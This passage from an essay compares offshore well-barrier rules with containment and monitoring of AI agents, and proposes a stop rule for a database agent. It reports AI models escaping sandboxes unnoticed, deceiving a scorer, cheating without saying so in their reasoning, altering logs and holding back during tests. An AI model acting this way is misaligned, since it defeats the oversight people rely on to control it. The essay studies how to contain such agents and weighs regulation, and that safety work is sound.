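- *Unnoticed escapes.* In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor in this test saw only the model's actions.

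The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. Still, the result suggests that a company can't solve the problem simply by ignoring the reasoning and watching the actions.

The decline may be a side effect of making models better. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Later training can give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor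 through their reasoning.

OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but later models may not be as open. In separate tests for cheating, AISI found that every model tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning.

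A company should therefore treat an alarm from the reasoning as a sign of trouble, but not treat the absence of one as evidence that a barrier is intact. It also needs to calibrate its monitor, for example by staging forbidden actions in a copy of the system, counting how many the monitor catches, and repeating the exercise for each new model.

### A status table and stop rule for the database agent

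The table below is a proposal for adapting the four colours to the database agent. It assumes that the company has built and tested both barriers against copying customer data, and that the automatic five-minute check on the proxy now covers both.

| Status | Condition | What happens to the agent | Who may let it continue or restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Both barriers passed their last full test, nothing has changed since, and the latest checks succeeded | It works normally | No decision needed |
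| Yellow | Both barriers meet every criterion, but there is a specific reason for concern, such as a newly published flaw in software they share or a monitor that is offline | It finishes its current operation and starts no new ones | The engineer on duty, for up to 24 hours and with a written reason |
| Orange | One barrier has missed a criterion or a check, and the other has just passed an extra check | It loses all access to the database within 60 seconds, and the system revokes its credentials and cancels its scheduled jobs | The security lead and an engineer who did not make the repair, after the barrier passes its full test |
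| Red | One barrier has failed and the other is degraded or unverified, or customer data may have left | As for orange, and the outer boundary also blocks all outgoing traffic from the database | The head of security and the executive responsible for customer data, after both barriers pass their full tests and staff have replaced every secret the agent could have read |

If either barrier fails, or the company lacks current evidence that both are intact, the agent automatically loses access to live data. It regains access only after the affected barrier passes its full test again. Anyone on duty may stop the agent, but neither the agent nor any other AI system may restart it.

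Under guideline 117, an orange well usually needs no urgent action. Orange is stricter here because an agent may keep looking for a way through the one remaining barrier, and because stopping maintenance overnight costs the company little. Yellow is limited to 24 hours so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent. When the limit expires, the engineer has to fix the problem or treat the status as orange.

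In the worst case, the primary barrier fails just after a check. The next check comes five minutes later, the alarm may take another minute, and the cut-off takes up to a minute more. The secondary barrier may therefore be the only barrier for seven minutes, which is long enough for the agent to copy a lot of data if that barrier has a hole too.

False alarms will sometimes stop the agent. Checking two barriers every five minutes takes 576 checks a day, so if one check in 10,000 fails by mistake, the agent will stop about once every 17 days, which seems tolerable. If false alarms are much more frequent, engineers will be tempted to ignore the rule, so the company should make the checks more reliable instead of letting the agent run after a failed check.

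Cutting off the agent in the middle of an update can cause damage, much as closing a shear ram cuts the drill pipe. Databases can usually undo an unfinished change, but some maintenance jobs leave systems in a broken state if they stop halfway. The company should list these jobs, run them only when the barrier status is green, and practise recovering from an interruption. Blocking all outgoing traffic may also take the website offline. Management should approve that in advance so that staff can act at any hour without asking for permission.

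Under this rule, OpenAI's evaluation would have stopped on 27 June at the latest. It could not have restarted on 7 July without a full test of the rebuilt service, including a supervised escape attempt by the strongest model. Agents found the remaining flaw within about a day of the actual restart, so a test of similar length would have had a fair chance of finding it beforehand.

The company should also rehearse the rule. Once a month, someone can make a check fail on purpose without warning the engineer on duty, and record how long the agent keeps its access.

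## Who verifies the barriers, and what the law requires

Under the stop rule for the database agent, the company tests its own barriers, rates their condition and decides when the agent may restart. Its customers might want an independent verifier to check, meaning someone who did not build the barriers and loses nothing by reporting their flaws. This sense of independence differs from the one used for barriers, where two barriers are independent if one can hold when the other fails.

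A system can have independent barriers without independent verification, or the reverse. Suppose the company runs its two barriers from separate accounts, and the engineer who built both also signs the test records. The barriers may well be independent, but the only evidence comes from someone who would have to report their own mistakes. If an outside firm instead spends a month testing the sandbox, the proxy and the withheld credentials and finds no fault, all three are very well verified, but they still count as one barrier because they aren't independent of each other.

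Outside scrutiny can reveal that two barriers depend on each other, as the IRIS study did at Gullfaks C, but the operator still has to separate them. A verifier can also create a new dependence between them. If one firm tests both of the company's barriers with the same faulty script, both can pass with the same flaw.

### Who checks a well in Norway

Norwegian law sets few fixed numbers for well barriers. Section 48 of the facilities regulations, in Havtil's *Well barriers*, requires operators to design barriers that prevent unintended inflow and outflow, last for the well's lifetime and allow their performance to be verified. The section specifies a number only for production wells that operators temporarily abandon without a completion string (the tubing and equipment through which the well produces), which must have at least two "qualified and independent" barriers. The general two-barrier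 rule is in the industry standard instead.

Section 48 doesn't specify who verifies the barriers. Under the standard, the crew tests the barriers and an authorised person accepts each result. Operators also rate their own wells, using the four colours from the regulator's yearly review. The regulator can intervene when this self-checking fails, as it did after Gullfaks C, when it investigated and ordered an outside study.

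### Who checks a well in US waters

The US rules are much more detailed, and several address what went wrong at Macondo, where the crew tested the cement without agreed pass criteria. Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), an early set of changes, requires a registered professional engineer to certify the casing and cementing. It also adopts an industry standard that sets out the tests cement must pass to count as a barrier.

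The current rules, as of July 2026, are in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Before a rig leaves a well, the operator must install two independent barriers, at least one of them mechanical. eCFR's *Oil and Gas Well-Completion Operations* requires the same in the exposed centre of a well before the crew removes the production tree or the well control equipment. The rules also require a mechanical barrier in addition to cement for the final string of casing, with the stated purpose of preventing flow if the cement fails. A second cement barrier might fail from the same cause as the first.

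On wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, operators also need two independent barriers in each annular flow path, the ring-shaped space around a string of casing. The rule gives cement and the seal assembly as examples. In the Norwegian drawing for drilling, the cement and the wellhead are elements of the same barrier. "Two independent barriers" can therefore mean different things in the two countries, because something that blocks a single route qualifies as a barrier under the American rule, while the Norwegian standard requires a complete envelope.

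The operator, outside engineers and the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), divide the checking as follows:

| What needs checking | Who checks it | What BSEE does |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the casing and cement | A registered professional engineer certifies that the design suits the expected conditions | Receives the certificate with the application to drill |
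| Barriers left behind when the rig moves off | The operator installs them | Approves them |
| Negative pressure test | The operator writes the procedure and pass criteria, runs the test and records the results | Approves the procedure and criteria in advance, and any retest after a failure |
| Blowout preventer | An independent third party verifies that it can cut the pipe in use and then seal the well | Evaluates the third party's qualifications |
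| Capping stack, a device for closing a well that has blown out | An independent third party witnesses the pressure tests | Witnesses them too, if available |
| Emergency drills | The crew holds one every week | May order one during an inspection |

The engineer who certifies the casing design must also have taken part in the design process, so the certificate is valuable but is not independent verification. For the blowout preventer, an independent engineering firm, registered engineer or classification society (an organisation that checks ships and rigs against technical rules) must do the verification. In most of these steps BSEE reviews documents, though it also inspects rigs.

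Under these rules, BP would have needed approval for its step-by-step plan to replace the mud with seawater, including the barriers in place, how the crew would test them, and how it would monitor the fluid going in and out. When pressure built up on the drill pipe, the crew would have had to investigate immediately. If it found that the test had failed, it would have had to correct the problem and get approval before testing again. The operator still makes the first judgement about whether a test has failed, so a crew that believed in the bladder effect might still have decided that the test had passed, but it would have had to judge the result against criteria that somebody else had approved.

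The US rules have also changed with the politics. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a tracker of federal policy, lists a major rule in 2016 and revisions in 2019 and 2023. When BSEE issued the 2023 revision, it said the 2019 one had weakened certain safety provisions. BSEE published its latest proposal, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, in February 2026. According to Harvard EELP, operators would no longer have to submit the qualifications of their third-party verifiers, only show them on request. The text in force in July still required operators to submit them. If BSEE adopts the change, third parties will still check blowout preventers, but BSEE may review their qualifications less often.

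### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the California Legislature's analysis, companies that develop the largest models and have revenues above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic harms. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on their risk assessments that discloses whether they used third parties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the framework covers how a developer governs its internal use of models. This matters for containment because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during the companies' own training and testing. Violations carry civil penalties, according to *California SB 53* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

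ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum standard for a developer's commitments. By this account, a developer could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI also criticises the law for lacking a robust requirement for third-party verification. ARI was arguing against using the law as a national model, so it had reason to stress the weaknesses. If its reading is right, the developer decides how many safeguards to have, whether they should be independent and what counts as a pass.

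If a developer wrote a two-barrier rule into its framework, with acceptance criteria and a supervised escape test like the one Anthropic now recommends to evaluators, it would still have a legal duty to follow that rule until it changed the framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. ARI preferred the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 because it required "reasonable" safety protocols, which would be a pass criterion, though a vague one. But the governor negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law, so ARI's description may not fit the final version.

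Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, they can confirm that it tested the barrier it described, but not that one barrier was enough.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Of these four texts, it is probably the closest to the well rules. Developers that sign it commit to defining measurable risk tiers and deciding in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, including a safety margin. They choose their own mitigations, which must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. They also commit to having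 qualified independent evaluators test their models, except in cases such as when they have searched for an evaluator and found none.

### What outsiders can't verify from a published framework

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how much an outsider can learn from such frameworks. They used public documents to reconstruct a typical leading AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They assumed that the company already had a sandbox, access controls, monitoring and human review, and then applied three methods from safety engineering:

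- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats the published frameworks as a description of a design and looks for missing parts, such as a control with nobody in charge of it.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what and looks for ways in which a control could come too late or have the wrong effect.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work could build up into a hazard even though nothing has failed.

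The STECA analysis found that the public documents were fairly detailed about sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but much less so about responsibility. They named nobody to maintain the access policy, to assess catastrophic risk and write the quarterly summaries, to pause or restrict a system, or to report incidents. They identified who could expand a deployment but not who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't verify that, even though the law requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries. OpenAI's account of its July incident also did not name who approves restoring a service.

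One hazard in the STPA analysis is that the order to stop an agent comes after the agent has done the harm. The signal may be slow to reach the person in charge, or the company's approval procedure may take too long. OpenAI's responders faced this kind of delay in July, a month after the study.

The FRAM analysis suggests how safeguards that start out independent could weaken together. The same group typically sets the sandbox rules, the alert thresholds and the review requirements. Over several months, they grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and too many alerts, so every safeguard loosens at once. The beta factor, $\beta$, rises although nobody has changed the design.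 An auditor who only confirmed that every safeguard was present would miss this.

Safeguards can also lose their calibration as soon as the company installs a new model, because its monitor is still set up for the old one. They can weaken more slowly as the agent's code and tests accumulate in the company's software. The agent's work then becomes the baseline for reviewers and automated checks, which makes any consistent bias in it harder to notice.

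These are hypotheses. The researchers had no data from inside any company, and they say other analysts might have found different hazards. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, but an agent might try to.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators consider asking for regular operational figures as well as frameworks, such as the share of agent activity under monitoring, the time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. For the database company, one such figure would be the age of each entry in the proxy's approved list. Some of these details could help an attacker, so under the proposal the public would receive totals or redacted figures, and a designated auditor would receive the full data in confidence.

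### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents independently. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. If the term began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, it ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December.

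The agreement has already been useful, because Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed, including the fourth incident, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic says that Irregular, which built the test environments, is also investigating. Irregular may be well placed to find the technical fault, but it is examining its own work.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of an outside check can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the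 evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions, so readers at least know that they can't check most of the basis for its conclusions.

Payment could also put pressure on verifiers. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR's investigation at OpenAI lasted six days on site and was unpaid. Working unpaid protects an investigator's independence, but it would be hard to sustain for annual audits of every large developer. The US well rules don't require verifiers to work unpaid, and rely partly on professional registration and the regulator's review of their qualifications.

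An investigation after an incident can explain which barrier failed, but it comes too late to protect the people affected. BSEE can withhold approval before work starts. METR can recommend changes, but this agreement gives it no say in when Anthropic resumes testing.

### Goals or barrier counts

One could argue that AI laws should not copy the two-barrier rule, but should instead set a safety goal and let the company decide how to meet it. Under this approach, called goal-based regulation, the company often has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988.

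The reasoning is that companies know their systems best and that detailed rules fall behind in fast-changing industries, and AI changes faster than most. A law passed two years ago might have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, which is now becoming less informative. Requiring a fixed number of barriers could also be wasteful for an agent that can do little damage, and it gives companies a reason to relabel weak safeguards as barriers.

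The objection to setting goals is that their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator can judge whether a company has met them. A review of the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 found that safety cases can turn into mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that they work as regulation. The company also writes its own safety case, and people who want to continue can be very good at finding reasons to, as the Macondo crew was. A rule that the second barrier must be in place and tested is harder to argue with.

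Regulators of oil and gas wells combine the two approaches. Norway sets goals in law and leaves most of the numbers to an industry standard. Shale Experts' *U.S. BSEE Releases New Offshore Drilling Regulations*, which reproduces the official announcement of the 2016 rule, describes the rule as a mixture of fixed requirements and performance targets. For example, the current US rules require drilling mud to be at least 0.5 pounds per gallon (60 kilograms per cubic metre) lighter than the weight that would fracture the weakest rock. In the example well, with mud of 1,300 kilograms per cubic metre, the rock would have to withstand mud of 1,360. An operator may use a smaller margin if it justifies it with evidence such as data from nearby wells, and BSEE approves.

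Exceptions like this make a fixed rule workable, but regulators can grant too many. Harvard EELP refers to reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule by May 2019.

Rules need not be lighter for new technology either. Safety+Health's *Offshore safety agency final rule bolsters approval process* describes a US process for approving "new or unusual technology", including equipment that nobody has used before in the region under the expected conditions. In some cases, the operator must get an independent review.

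A similar mixture would probably suit AI agents. The law could require two independent barriers where an agent could cause serious, irreversible harm, and written pass criteria before each test. Developers would choose the design, and could use an alternative to the second barrier if an independent assessor agreed that it protected people equally well.

Such a law would also need to define a barrier, or developers could meet the requirement by relabelling what they already have. The US well rules partly address this by naming things that don't qualify. Under those rules, for example, a dual float valve (a pair of one-way valves in the casing) is not a mechanical barrier by itself. An AI rule could similarly exclude system prompts.

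## Whether the comparison between wells and AI agents holds

Legislators who wrote a two-barrier rule for AI agents would be borrowing it from engineers who contain a physical substance. The argument that the rule will also work for agents has five premises:

1. Engineers can specify the outflow they want to prevent.
2. They can put an upper limit on the load the barriers will face.
3. Barriers do not fail because something is trying to defeat them.
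4. Engineers can safely test the barriers at full load.
5. Work can stop while someone restores a lost barrier.

Some of these are only partly true of wells, so the fair comparison is with wells as they are.

### Specifying the unwanted outflow

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making "one of the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, that would give specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use, much like the acceptance criteria in a well standard.

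Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies to these remarks. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was previously a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's corona. Those colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a part might have to output a measurement every few milliseconds within set limits of noise and drift. Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI might, for example, found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet.

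One answer is to specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AGI that obeys the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is, and that one that obeys the spirit needs only a single entry, "Don't do bad things".

This is a good argument about rules that an AI has to follow, but a containment barrier doesn't depend on the agent following a rule. The database company's criterion that no customer record may reach an unapproved account describes the boundary the barrier has to hold, whatever the agent decides. A commenter on the essay similarly suggests that designers can specify the unwanted outcome and the system states in which it could happen. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, they treat being outside during a thunderstorm as a state to prevent.

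Boundaries have loopholes too, as the upload from Claude Cowork showed. But once engineers know of a loophole in a network rule, they can close it for every agent that uses the network.

The objection is stronger when the harm comes from an action the agent is allowed to take. The database agent is allowed to delete duplicate orders but not real ones, and telling them apart depends on what the data mean. The company can only specify substitutes, such as a limit on how many rows the agent can delete and a backup it can't reach. An AGI running a company could do most of its harm through contracts, prices and other authorised decisions, so a boundary could prevent very little of it.

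Specifications are also easier to write for one use than for all uses. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. In their experience, even an electric motor for cars is hard to analyse without knowing how the car will use it. The company that runs the database is therefore better able to list the unwanted effects than the model's developer, who doesn't know what the agent will be connected to.

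Achiam and Byrnes disagree less than their language suggests. Byrnes considers high-reliability engineering practices the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, and blames AI companies for building systems that nobody knows how to apply them to. Current models also give some support to Achiam's approach, since developers already write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave. The first premise seems true for copying customer data, partly true for deletions, and false for the AGI that Byrnes describes.

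### Limiting the load

A crew can't measure a reservoir's pressure until the drill bit reaches it, and their estimate before then is often wrong. *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II* (Holand, 2017), a study for the US regulator, found 265 kicks in 1,121 wells begun in the Gulf of Mexico between 2011 and 2015. Holand attributes about 70% of the kicks in two earlier deepwater samples from the Gulf to unexpectedly high pressure or mud that was too light.

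The error has a limit, though. Fluid in the rock can hardly push harder than the weight of the rock above it, because it would lift or crack that rock. For the example well, with 3,000 metres of rock at an average of 2,300 kilograms per cubic metre, the limit is

$$p_{\max} \approx 2{,}300 \times 9.81 \times 3{,}000 \approx 68 \text{ megapascals}$$

which is nearly twice the reservoir's actual pressure of 36. An engineer who knew only the depth could still choose casing strong enough for the worst case.

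No physical law usefully limits what the next AI model will be able to do. A company may replace its model several times a year, and each new one may get past the barriers by routes that the last one missed. The load on the barriers also depends on how hard the model tries to get past them. That effort fell between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests, but a company can't rely on it falling with each new model.

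The barriers can also change if they contain AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for Equinor (formerly Statoil), apply the company's barrier management to AI in oil and gas. They warn that AI that learns and adapts, unlike traditional automation, may not keep performing as it did when engineers qualified it. They recommend qualifying such systems throughout their life.

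The company can't limit the agent's ability, but it can limit the resources available to it. A more capable model can't use a credential that isn't in the sandbox, although it may be better at obtaining one elsewhere. The company can also treat every pass as valid only for a named model with stated access and a maximum run time. This is more work than a well requires because models, unlike reservoirs, become stronger every few months.

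Even the engineers who design well barriers leave out part of the load. According to Holand, blowout preventers are not designed around the flow rate in the well, and one may fail to close if the well is already flowing fast. Crews rely on early detection to close it in time, and a limit on refusals serves a similar purpose for an agent.

### A load that searches for gaps

Gas has no intentions, but it presses on every surface it reaches and flows through any opening. An agent that tries one route after another may test a barrier for existing flaws less thoroughly than a reservoir does.

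The greater difference is that an agent can act against its barriers deliberately. Gas can erode steel, but it can't study the barrier, alter the pressure record, persuade the driller to open a valve or hold back during a test. An agent might do the equivalent of all of these. Some of OpenAI's agents altered logs in 2026, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It is therefore unsafe to assume that no agent is trying to defeat the barriers, even if most agents mean no harm.

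Security engineers assume the opposite, that an opponent will look for the weakest point. They give each program only the permissions it needs, plan for successful break-ins, and hire people to attack their systems. Security engineering is the closer model for deciding what to build. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because companies often keep systems with known flaws running until a repair is ready. The well rule is stricter about stopping, so the two approaches complement each other.

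An agent also differs from the usual attacker because it starts inside the company, with credentials that the company gave it. This makes it more like an employee with bad judgement than a burglar. But the company has advantages that it wouldn't have with a person. It can run copies of the agent a thousand times from the same starting point, erase its memory between jobs and stop it instantly.

Wells sometimes face threats from outside. Of the 26 losses of control in producing wells that Holand lists for 2000–2015, 12 had external causes, a category that includes storms, ship collisions and military activity. If a hurricane wrecks the valves on a platform, the safety valve and other parts deep in the well have to hold, and their distance from the platform protects them. Keeping an AI agent's barriers in a separate account serves the same purpose, provided that nothing the agent can reach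 gives access to that account.

### Testing at full load

Byrnes doubts that anyone can test AGI under the conditions that matter. The spacecraft sensor had to work on its first visit to the corona, and it did. The engineers had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and had checked those models against detailed measurements from many smaller tests. Nobody has models like that for AGI. Making the AI more powerful in small steps wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere by first testing one with a tenth of the yield, then a fifth. Each safe test shows little about the full-sized bomb.

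A commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks instead, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacks. Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car to drive at under 10 kilometres an hour on a warm, dry indoor track. The car could be 99.99% reliable there and still fail on a cold, wet road.

The objection applies more to an agent's behaviour than to the boundary around it. The company runs its escape test in a copy of the sandbox and both barriers, and this copy can be very similar to the real system. A model may hold back during the test to appear harmless, so its failure to escape doesn't show how strong an attack the boundary can withstand. The company can make the test harder by using human attackers and giving them the full configuration, the source code and more time than any maintenance run lasts. This is the nearest equivalent to testing a pipe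 above its working pressure. For some small pieces of software, a proof that covers every possible output can replace part of the test.

Well crews don't reproduce the worst case either when they test a blowout preventer. They normally close it in a quiet well and apply pressure to it, which doesn't show that it will close against a full blowout.

The test also has to be safe. In the database company's test, the worst likely result is that invented records reach a test receiver. But if a model is capable enough that its escape from the test would be a disaster, no test at full load is safe, and Byrnes's objection still holds.

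### Stopping while someone restores a barrier

Shutdown helps more with agents than with wells. Stopping an agent usually removes the load on its barriers, unless the agent has left scheduled jobs or copies of itself running elsewhere. After a well is closed, the reservoir keeps pushing, and the casing and cement may carry more pressure than before.

Companies may not be willing to stop. Another commenter on the essay, who has long worked on large cloud systems, suspects that competition will prevent any serious slowdown for safety. Byrnes also thinks that AI companies mostly lack the culture, time and even desire to work this carefully. OpenAI's early restart in July 2026 is consistent with that.

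Oil companies also lose money when they stop, but they do stop. Statoil spent two months restoring a barrier at Gullfaks C, at great cost. Regulators and written rules take some of the decision away from the people under pressure to continue. AI companies could have the same, so this objection is about institutions, not the nature of agents.

The ability to stop can also disappear gradually. Ringstad and colleagues list operators losing their skills as a risk when AI takes over their tasks. If the database company's engineers haven't done the maintenance themselves for two years, a week without the agent could be more dangerous than a week with one barrier. They should probably do the maintenance by hand one night a month. If an agent runs something that can't be switched off, such as a power grid, it needs a fallback that works without the agent.

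### How well two barriers have worked in wells

SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has a database of offshore blowouts and smaller releases going back to the 1950s. SINTEF classifies an event as a blowout if all the planned technical barriers failed or the crew's attempts to activate them failed, and as a well release if the available barriers stopped the flow.

Norway, the United Kingdom and the US Gulf have all generally followed the two-barrier principle, according to Holand. The most dangerous events are surface blowouts from deep zones, which the crew reaches after installing the blowout preventer. The figures for drilling between 2000 and 2015 are:

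| Type of well | US Gulf of Mexico | Other regulated areas |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 9 blowouts in 3,971 wells | 1 in 3,998 |
| Development | 2 in 6,288 | 1 in 8,156 |

The other regulated areas are the UK, Norway, the Netherlands, Denmark, eastern Canada, Australia, Brazil and the US Pacific coast. Across all the areas, about one well in 1,700 had such a blowout during drilling.

That is a low rate, but the gap between the two columns shows how much the rate depends on things other than the number of barriers. If the true rates for exploration wells were equal, a split as uneven as nine to one would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Kicks are also more frequent in the Gulf. Holand suggests possible reasons, including deeper wells, narrower pressure margins, less advanced instruments in shallow water and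 different requirements for staff. Operators in the UK and Norway may also report fewer of their kicks.

The kicks give a rough idea of how often the secondary barrier fails once the primary one has failed. Holand estimates that one kick in 185 on fixed rigs in the Gulf, and one in 298 on floating rigs, became a surface blowout from a deep zone. Without a blowout preventer, crews would drill more cautiously, with heavier mud and more casing, and would avoid some wells altogether, so these figures don't show that the second barrier makes drilling about 200 times safer. The estimate also combines kicks from five years with blowouts from sixteen, and some kicks are probably missing from the data.

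To isolate the effect of the second barrier, researchers would need similar wells with only one, but operators don't drill deep wells that way. The closest case is drilling the top of the hole, where the fluid column is the only barrier. *SINTEF Offshore Blowout Database* (Holand, 2025) lists 12 surface blowouts from shallow zones in Norway and 2 from deep ones. The second barrier could explain this difference, but so could other features of shallow drilling. The rock is weaker, gas pockets are hard to predict, and floating rigs usually drill this part with seawater instead of heavier mud.

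Of 65 uncontrolled surface flows from deep zones worldwide between 2000 and 2015, the database marks only 3 where the operator hadn't followed the two-barrier principle. In 33 cases the equipment and procedures met North Sea requirements. Most wells follow the principle, so most blowouts will happen in wells that do. The figures therefore don't show that the principle is useless, but they do show that having two barriers on paper isn't enough. In about half of the losses of control during deep drilling, nobody noticed the kick until the well was flowing to the surroundings. Holand thinks timely detection would have prevented most of these, which suggests that monitoring matters about as much as the second barrier.

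This evidence is uneven. Holand rated the source information as low or very low quality for 68 of the 156 events, and noted that people involved in blowouts often hide their own and their colleagues' mistakes. The number of recorded incidents fell from 178 in the 1980s to 81 in the 2010s, but this doesn't show that the rate per well fell, because the number of wells drilled also varies. Operators in the US Gulf drilled 1,381 wells in 2000 and only 210 in 2015.

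### Leveson's systems criticism

Nancy Leveson, who tested multi-version programming with John Knight in the 1980s, later argued in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of a whole system and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. On this view, investigators who look for a series of failed barriers miss the interactions that caused the accident. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which whoever controls a hazardous process needs accurate feedback, a correct understanding of the process, sound rules for making decisions and the power to act.

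The Cowork upload fits this criticism well, because every control worked as designed and the data still got out. Macondo fits it too, because the crew had the feedback it needed but misunderstood it.

Barrier engineers can reply that a good barrier analysis includes more than equipment. Ringstad and colleagues count safety-critical tasks as barrier elements and say that the organisation around them can weaken a barrier. A company can also check whether it has two tested boundaries more easily than whether all the interactions in its system are safe, and a rule that an inspector can apply quickly is valuable even if it's incomplete.

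Leveson is still largely right about what counting barriers leaves out. Two sound barriers don't protect a company whose managers keep granting exceptions to both. It makes sense to use a systems method to find unwanted effects and unclear responsibilities, then apply the two-barrier rule to the worst of those effects.

### Whether barriers lead to more dangerous agents

A stranger objection is that safety measures can make things worse by allowing people to build more dangerous systems. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. At a height of four feet she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her is a mistake. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

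1. A serious failure will happen.
2. The more powerful the AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a very implausible conclusion, and examine three kinds of reply. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than danger. Holists look at all the consequences, not just the first failure. Mitigators try to limit the damage.

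Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect control. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the result would be.

Evidence from wells partly supports this. Blowout preventers helped oil companies move into deep water. In the US Gulf and the other regulated areas, Holand found no drilling blowouts that spilled more than 500 barrels of oil between 1980 and 1999, but three between 2000 and 2015. By far the largest was the Macondo blowout, which happened in deep water. Three events are too few to establish a trend. Crews may also take more risks when they trust their equipment. Holand believes that crews in the Canadian Beaufort Sea were "drilling for kicks" when they had 42 kicks in 86 wells.

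The argument is weaker against a two-barrier rule than against safety measures in general. Chalk only helps the climber go up, whereas this rule also requires her to stop when one of her two ropes is damaged. The loss of one barrier gives warning before any harm occurs, so people can learn from it without a fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because a falling climber could grab them.

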